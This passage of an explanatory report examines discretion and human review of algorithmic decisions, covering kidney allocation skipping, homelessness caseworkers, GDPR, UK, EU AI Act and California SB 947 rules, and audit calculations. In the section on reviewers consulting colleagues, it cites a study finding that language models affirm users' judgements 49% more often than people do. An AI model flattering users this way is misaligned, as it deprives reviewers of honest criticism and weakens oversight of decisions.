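Some of these differences are almost inevitable. The list favours people who have waited longest, so anyone far down it has probably spent less time on dialysis. The patients in the first column were also near the very top, and those who would have been next in line for the second kidney might have resembled the first-column patients less. But the formula gives no points for private insurance or a degree, so it is troubling that the exceptions went more often to people who had them.

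Those patients could have benefited without anyone deliberately favouring them. An open offer helps only people registered at a centre that receives it, and Ashlagi and Roth note that a small number of centres perform most of these transplants. Procurement organisations also seem to have regular partners. Yu (2026) said in an interview in *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?* that these relationships may influence where kidneys go, and that skipped centres may never learn that a kidney was available.

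### Does skipping save kidneys?

The main defence of allocating organs out of order is that it rescues organs that would otherwise go to waste. *Machine Learning Predictions for Assessing Hard-to-Place Deceased Donor Kidneys* (Guan, Studnia and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this, using models trained to predict which kidneys would go unused. Donors whose kidneys were allocated out of order had a higher predicted risk of non-use than donors whose kidneys were allocated in order, but a lower one than donors whose kidneys went unused. Procurement organisations were therefore choosing harder-to-place kidneys to some extent, but not only the hardest.

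In 2020, when one of a donor's kidneys had already been placed in order, procurement organisations typically started skipping patients at position 393 for the other. By 2024, they started at position 28, after offers to about ten centres. That is early to conclude that nobody on the list wants a kidney, especially when someone has just accepted the other one from the same donor. Most of the kidneys placed out of order also went to a different centre from the donor's other kidney. The out-of-order kidneys spent about 24 hours in cold storage, compared with 19 for those placed in order. Part of the extra time may be the delay that led to the skipping, so the difference doesn't prove that skipping was slower than continuing down the list.

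Nationally, the share of recovered kidneys that went unused rose by 6.8% between 2020 and 2023, even as skipping became much more common. The rise might have been larger without skipping, because procurement organisations were also recovering more kidneys of marginal quality. Every kidney in Yu and colleagues' study reached a patient, so their data cannot show whether skipping reduced waste. The evidence suggests that skipping saves some kidneys and that organisations often do it before they need to, but it does not show how many kidneys fall into each group.

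In February 2025, the federal health secretary told the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets the allocation rules, to propose clearer policies and a plan for enforcing them, according to OPTN (2025). In August, the health department published a dashboard that tracks skipping for all organs. The rate fell from 19% in 2024 to 15.2% in June 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network*.

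By April 2026, the network had prepared criteria for deciding which kidneys need faster placement. It had also prepared a standard definition of an offer, and staff would have to document offers electronically. OPTN (2026) reports that early data showed a fall in skipping since 2025, which the network's board took as a sign that closer oversight was already changing behaviour. Other parts of the plan were still in development or on hold.

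Written criteria could make many of these exceptions part of the ranking. Ashlagi and Roth propose recalculating the list as refusals and test results arrive, so the next offer goes to whoever ranks first on current information. They also suggest offering a difficult kidney to several centres at once and giving it to the highest-ranked patient whose centre accepts. This would keep most of the speed of an open offer, but a centre could no longer pick a favoured patient. *Fixing a Mismatch* suggests a simpler rule that gives older kidneys to older patients nearby, which many surgeons would already prefer.

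### When caseworkers depart from a priority score

Homelessness services also have far more applicants than places. Many, including those in Los Angeles, score applicants with a survey and give priority to the most vulnerable. Caseworkers may know that a person with a lower score would benefit more from a particular kind of help.

*Beyond Automation* (Pokharel, 2025) describes a study by Pokharel, Das and Fowler of caseworkers in St. Louis, Missouri, when no strict formula determined who got which service. The researchers looked for short sets of yes-or-no questions that reproduced most of the caseworkers' decisions. They then treated decisions that did not fit these simple rules as discretionary.

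Caseworkers made discretionary decisions mainly for households they considered less vulnerable, and these households benefited significantly more than they would have from random departures. This is evidence that caseworkers used knowledge of the households, as the Colorado child protection teams seem to have done, although random departures are a low standard for comparison. The researchers also inferred the "rules" from what caseworkers usually did, so the study does not show how the results compare with strictly following an official score.

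Raising the average benefit can also conflict with giving priority to those in most need. Suppose a place in a housing programme would raise one family's chance of staying housed from 50% to 90%, and a more vulnerable person's chance from 10% to 30%. The family would gain more by this measure, but if caseworkers always choose on that basis, the most vulnerable people will keep waiting. An agency has to decide how to balance the two aims.

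Pokharel and colleagues also asked language models, including Llama 3 and a DeepSeek model, to rank real St. Louis applicants by priority. To compare two rankings of the same *n* people, they used Spearman's rank correlation,

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between a person's positions in the two rankings. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. If a model ranks five households A, B, C, D, E on one run and B, D, A, E, C on the next, *ρ* is only 0.3.

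The rankings correlated very weakly, both between models and between runs of the same model. They also differed from the vulnerability scores and the caseworkers' decisions, even though the models seemed to agree with people when comparing two applicants at a time. An applicant's place in the queue could therefore have depended on which run the agency used. The researchers gave the models no examples or special training, and the models were far weaker than those of late 2026. The result is a good reason to test a current model for consistency before it ranks anyone, but it does not predict how that model would perform.

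### How good exceptions add up to unequal access

A caseworker can help only the people whose circumstances they know about. Let *n* be the share of people with a good claim to an exception whose circumstances come to the attention of staff, and *b* the share of those whom staff believe. If staff make an exception for everyone they believe, the share of deserving people who receive one is

*E* = *nb*.

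Suppose staff hear about 80% of the good claims in one group and believe 75% of those, so 60% of the deserving people in that group get an exception. In another group, staff hear about 50% and believe 60% of those, so 30% get one. A supervisor who reviewed every exception would correctly find each one justified, but a deserving person in the first group is twice as likely to get one.

Someone who speaks little English may miss out on an exception because they don't know they can ask for one. A homeless applicant who distrusts officials may miss out by not mentioning an illness. For kidney patients, an exception depends on whether staff at a procurement organisation think to call their centre, and for Florida drivers it depends on which officer stops them.

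People who don't get an exception can rarely complain, because they usually don't know that anyone else got one. A driver who pays the full fine can't see that an officer wrote a lower speed on the previous driver's ticket. The agency therefore has to check a sample of people who were treated strictly according to the rule and count how many had as good a claim to an exception as those who got one. This is hard without good records. Even at a single Wisconsin transplant centre, Parajuli, Leverson and colleagues (2026), in *Recipient Selection and Outcomes After Out‐of‐Sequence Kidney Allocation*, had no standard data on why kidneys had been allocated out of order, so they could not test whether the same reasons applied to kidneys allocated in order.

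## What must a human reviewer be able to do for review to work?

Human review can fail because records are missing, but also because reviewers lack the time, authority or information to disagree with an algorithm, or disagree in the wrong cases. Laws in Europe, the UK and California now try to distinguish real review from just clicking "approve", mostly by listing powers that a reviewer must have. They rarely require evidence that reviewers with those powers make better decisions.

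### What do current laws count as human involvement?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article, reproduced in Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*, includes exceptions, such as for decisions necessary for a contract. It does not define how much a person must do before a decision stops being solely automated. According to Green, European regulators rule out token gestures in their guidance and expect reviewers to have the authority and competence to change the decision.

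In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In that case, a bank had refused someone a loan after receiving information from the German credit agency SCHUFA, which argued that only the bank had made a decision. The ruling largely prevents lenders from avoiding Article 22 by having another company calculate the score and their own staff make the decision. Having an employee sign every refusal therefore makes no legal difference if a low score almost always leads to one. Breaking the rule can be expensive. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, links an €825 million fine for Uber to automated decisions under Article 22.

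The UK has replaced Article 22 in its version of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016). The new Articles 22A to 22D took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. They define a decision as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Organisations can generally make significant decisions this way, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records, but they must tell people about the decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Ministers can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

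LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026) points out that human review has two legal roles in the UK. Review helps determine whether a decision is solely automated, and it can also be a duty that the organisation owes to the person affected. An employer that passes off a weak first review as meaningful can claim that the safeguards for automated decisions do not apply, so the person affected could miss out on a better review later.

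The UK regulator's draft guidance, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), sets out what makes human involvement meaningful. Reviewers should understand the system's limits, consider the relevant data and have the authority to change the decision before it takes effect. They should do this in every case, not just in occasional spot checks, and the organisation should record how they were involved. In November 2026, ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

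Employers often fall short of this standard without realising it. The ICO examined over 30 employers that used automated recruitment tools, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. Most thought the tools only supported managers' decisions, but the ICO found evidence that these employers were making solely automated decisions. In the ICO's case study, a manager studies the applicants rated green but only glances at those rated red before rejecting them, so there is no meaningful human involvement in the rejections.

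In the EU, Article 14 of the AI Act will add requirements for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, lending and public services. The article aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights (quoted in the Dutch data protection authority AP's *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention*, 2025). The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limitations, stay alert to automation bias and, where appropriate, disregard, override or stop it (summarised in Crick, *Human rights in the loop*, 2026). These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

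California's SB 947, signed on 30 September 2026 and effective from 1 July 2027, covers discipline and dismissal but not hiring. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system for these decisions. If it relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the output, for example with personnel files, the employee's work or witness interviews. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate or misleading, the employer may not use it. In a lawsuit over these rules, once someone shows that the employer used such a system, the employer must prove that it complied or did not rely primarily on the system. The penalty is $500 per violation.

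| Law | What counts as real involvement | Evidence that review works |
|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | The article gives no definition; regulators expect authority and competence to change the decision | No test of results |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | "Meaningful" involvement; the draft guidance expects active review of every case | No test of results, though the draft guidance expects a record of the review |
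| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The ability to understand, override and stop the system | Oversight must be effective, but the article sets no minimum for catching errors |
| California SB 947 | A person corroborates the output | The employer may have to prove that it complied, but not that its decisions improved |

### Do these rules make bad systems look safe?

Green argues that rules like these can do harm. Of the 41 policies in Green's 2022 survey, 20 restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasised staff discretion and seven required meaningful human input. None required an agency to test how well people worked with an algorithm before adopting it.

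Green's first objection is that people cannot reliably do the job these policies give them. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it, and explaining an algorithm's output can make people trust it even when it is wrong.

The second objection is that the promise of human review makes a doubtful system seem acceptable and shifts the blame to front-line staff. Green's example is a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS at sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But courts have a reason to use a score only if it is allowed to change some sentences, so any score they use has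 to be good enough to do that.

Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed poor investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the department's leaders had chosen the system, which the chief admitted was wrong 96% of the time.

Green proposes that agencies justify an algorithm before they use it. They would first rule out uses that violate basic rights, then consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, agencies could rely mostly on the algorithm. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In the remaining cases, people should decide alone unless tests show that the algorithm improves their decisions.

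The agency would test the oversight with members of the public in a laboratory, then with the staff who would use the algorithm, and keep monitoring it afterwards. It would publish its case and need approval from the public or an elected body. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar process for surveillance technology, which city departments cannot use until the city council discusses it in public and approves it.

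Later evidence weakens Green's first objection but supports the proposal. The article predates the randomised child protection trials in Colorado and Northampton County, where staff who could see a score got better results than staff who could not. People can therefore work well with an algorithm in some settings, but an agency cannot reliably know whether this is true of its own setting without a test. A laboratory test with members of the public may be misleading, because child protection workers hear allegations and consult colleagues in ways that are hard to reproduce.

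The proposal also requires more evidence for using an algorithm than for continuing existing practice. An agency whose staff decide alone would not have to show that they decide well, even though the New York bail study suggests that unaided judges make many avoidable mistakes. A fairer test would compare all three arrangements where the law allows it.

### What if the reviewer is there to hear an appeal?

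Green's critique matters less if review also exists to let people contest a decision and to make someone responsible for it. Crick, a scientific adviser to the UK government writing in a personal capacity, argues that the person affected by a decision matters as well as the reviewer. That person needs to know that AI played a part, understand enough to challenge the decision and have somewhere effective to take the challenge.

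An appeal can also succeed where routine review fails. Suppose a benefits system rejects a woman because it has confused her with someone of the same name. A reviewer with the same file might never notice, but the woman can point out the mistake once she learns the reason for the decision. The physicians who missed a failing system's errors had nobody to tell them what was wrong, so their results are weak evidence about whether a hearing officer could fix a mistake like this one.

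The argument from responsibility holds only if the reviewer had the time, information and authority to decide differently. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) discusses the responsibility gaps that can arise when people and AI share a task, leaving no one who can fairly answer for the result. Naming a reviewer who lacked any of those conditions leaves the gap open, and the reviewer takes the blame, as Elish and Green both warn. Neither argument shows that a reviewer makes a flawed system safe. Green proposes ending the assumption that human review works, not abolishing it.

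The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights (2026) took a similar view in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, after ten sessions of evidence. It concluded that the law gives developers too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, although these organisations are often less able to identify risks. As Crick reports, it also concluded that the "mere presence" of a person is not meaningful involvement. The committee thinks a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output.

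This standard is hard to meet because most reviewers see the recommendation before they decide. Having people record their own view first improved forecasts in one experiment but did not help physicians whose AI was failing. If the UK adopted the committee's standard, regulators would need a way to test whether reviewers decide independently, since reviewers may not know how much a recommendation has influenced them.

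The committee also wants regulators to approve high-risk systems before anyone uses them, and organisations to disclose and explain their use of AI (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). Prior approval would resemble Green's proposal if regulators examined the reviewers as well as the software. The government had two months to respond, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed without any commitments.

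### Should only proven reviewers have the power to override?

An agency could reserve overrides for staff whose past overrides were good. About one in ten judges in the mid-Atlantic bail study beat the algorithm, and judges' early results predicted their later ones. But the researchers identified the better judges only after the decisions had been made, and did not test what would happen if a court let only those judges overrule the algorithm.

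A reviewer's record also takes a long time to build. If 60% of a reviewer's overrides are right, it takes about 100 overrides with known results before luck becomes an unlikely explanation for being right more than half the time. Someone who overrides 10% of recommendations would need 1,000 cases to reach that number, and more if some outcomes are never known. Even then, if an agency had 60 reviewers whose overrides were really right half the time, one or two would probably score 60% or better by chance. The agency should therefore retest the reviewers it chooses on new cases. It should also assign cases at random, because a reviewer who gets easy cases will look skilled.

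Allowing only staff with a good enough record of accuracy to make exceptions removes more discretion than most other arrangements, because other staff cannot make any exceptions, even merciful ones. Leniency towards a sole carer would also count as a mistake in that record unless the agency had approved such leniency in advance. One compromise is to let anyone refer a case to a reviewer with a good record, who then decides.

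### New facts help more than a second opinion

Reviewers are more useful if they know something the algorithm does not. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) tested this in an experiment with 180 professional radiologists, who assessed chest X-rays. The experiment varied whether they saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not use.

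In this experiment, the clinical history made the radiologists' assessments more accurate. The AI's predictions, which were based on the same image the radiologists saw, did not improve accuracy on average, even though the AI alone was more accurate than about two-thirds of the radiologists.

SB 947 lets reviewers corroborate an output with the data that produced it, so it does not guarantee them any new facts. Suppose a warehouse's software recommends dismissing a worker who scans too few parcels. A supervisor could confirm the count in the scanning records and approve the dismissal without learning that the worker's scanner was broken, so asking the worker would be a better check.

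Giving reviewers more information does not reduce their discretion, but it takes time and gives them more chances to be misled, for example by a poor impression in an interview. The agency should check which facts have helped reviewers in the past. Even if a current language model has read the whole file, the affected person may know things that nobody has written down.

Reviewers can also get information from colleagues, as in the Colorado team meetings. Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that a confident AI output can discourage professionals from asking each other for advice. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than people did. A reviewer who asks such a model whether an override is sensible may therefore get less criticism than from a colleague.

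### Should a person or the machine decide each case alone?

Agarwal and colleagues found two reasons why the radiologists gained so little from the AI. They gave its predictions too little weight compared with their own, and they treated the two as separate evidence even though both came largely from the same image.

An invented example shows why the second mistake matters. A radiologist thinks a patient has a 20% chance of pneumonia, or odds of 1 to 4. A shadow on the X-ray multiplies these odds by four, to 1 to 1, or 50%. The AI detects the same shadow and also predicts 50%. Its prediction adds no new evidence, so the radiologist should stay at 50%. A radiologist who treats it as new evidence will multiply the odds by four again, to 4 to 1, or 80%.

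The AI's confident predictions improved radiologists' assessments, but its uncertain ones made them worse. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is usually best to give each case either to the AI or to a radiologist working without it. For example, a hospital could let the AI clear the X-rays it is confident about and send the others to radiologists without showing them its predictions.

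The result depends on how often the AI is wrong when it is confident, and the AI in this experiment was much older than the systems of late 2026. A better AI would probably handle a larger share of the cases. During the experiment, the radiologists also could not examine the patients or talk to the doctors treating them.

Dividing cases this way removes all discretion from the cases the machine decides and leaves it intact in the rest. The law may not allow this. SB 947 would prohibit an employer from dismissing anyone on a machine's decision alone, while UK law would generally permit automated decisions with safeguards. The manager in the ICO's case study leaves the red applicants to the machine in practice. If the employer did so openly, those applicants would at least have a right to human intervention.

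An agency should also check who ends up in each queue. People with short or unusual records may get less certain scores, so they may wait longer or face closer questioning than people the machine approves at once.

### What do written reasons reveal?

Written reasons let a supervisor or an appeal body check whether an override rested on a relevant fact. There is little direct evidence that written reasons improve decisions. Green includes written justification and supervisor approval among the methods that researchers still need to evaluate.

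Requiring written reasons can discourage reviewers from using their discretion, depending on when they must give them. If reviewers must explain every override but can agree with one click, a tired reviewer has a reason to agree. Some Virginia pretrial officers avoided recording overrides. An agency can reduce this bias toward agreement by also requiring a reason for a random share of agreements. Short reasons that name a fact, such as "the earlier missed hearing was during a hospital stay", are quick to write and possible to verify.

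The reasons people give for their decisions can be sincere but incomplete. In Anthropic's trial, most analysts repeated at least one of the AI agent's arguments when they explained their choices, but few mentioned the agent. An auditor should therefore compare the reasons staff give with what they do across many cases, including those where they made no exception.

### Checking overrides by group

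Green recommends that agencies track overrides to look for racial disparities. Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment* reports that the regulator expects regular testing and monthly reviews for bias in recruitment. Since equal override rates can hide unequal treatment, an audit has to record the direction of each override and compare people with similar claims.

Group audits take away less discretion than the other controls on reviewers, since they leave each decision with the person who made it. But reviewers who know that a manager watches the totals may start making decisions to balance them. A small office's monthly figures will also vary a lot by chance, so a manager should look for patterns that persist.

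### How to run a small audit

An office can combine these checks without specialist software. For every case, staff should log the recommendation, the final decision, the reason for any override, the person's group and, if known, the later outcome. They should also keep the original inputs, so that nobody can hide an override by changing an answer and rerunning the score.

Suppose a housing office logs 2,000 applications, half from each of two groups, and staff override 200 recommendations. The office randomly picks 100 of the overrides and 200 of the 1,800 agreements. Experienced staff from elsewhere then decide these cases afresh. They see the file and any new facts the first reviewer recorded, but not the recommendation or the original decision.

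If this panel agrees with 58 of the 100 overrides, the estimated share of right overrides, *q*, is 0.58. The override rate, *r*, is 0.1. The change in accuracy is

*r*(2*q* − 1) = 0.1 × 0.16 = 0.016,

or a gain of 1.6 percentage points. With only 100 overrides checked, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 3.6. If the panel checked all 200 and agreed with the same share, the range would narrow to a gain of between 0.2 and 3 points.

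The sample of agreements shows how many mistakes the staff missed. If the panel disagrees with 16 of the 200, or 8%, then about 144 of the 1,800 recommendations that staff accepted were probably wrong. Staff corrected about 116 mistakes with their overrides, so they caught roughly 45% of the algorithm's mistakes.

The office can calculate the effect on the gap between groups from the log alone.

| | Group A | Group B |
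|---|---|---|
| Applications | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Algorithm would approve | 600 | 500 |
| Staff change refusal to approval | 30 | 60 |
| Staff change approval to refusal | 60 | 50 |
| Final approvals | 570 | 510 |

Let *P* be the final approval rate for a group and *R* the rate the algorithm recommended. The change in the gap is

(*P*ₐ − *P*ᵦ) − (*R*ₐ − *R*ᵦ) = (57% − 51%) − (60% − 50%) = −4 percentage points.

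Here, staff narrowed the gap from ten points to six. To find out whether access also became more equal, the office should look only at applicants the panel would approve and compare the share that staff approved in each group. The sample contains half of the overrides but only a ninth of the agreements, so each sampled override should count as two cases and each sampled agreement as nine.

The panel's answers are opinions, and its members may share the reviewers' prejudices. Having two people decide each sampled case separately shows how far experienced staff agree. Where the office later learns the outcome, it can also check whether the panel predicted that outcome better than the first reviewer did. The selective labels problem remains, because the office can't observe how rejected applicants would have turned out if accepted.

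A much stronger algorithm would make too few mistakes for this sample to measure how well staff catch them. The office could then take closed cases with known answers, attach wrong recommendations to some, and mix them all into the reviewers' work without letting the results affect any real applicant. If staff catch 20 of 50 planted mistakes, the true share they catch is probably between 26% and 54%. They may do better or worse with the algorithm's own mistakes, which could be harder to spot.
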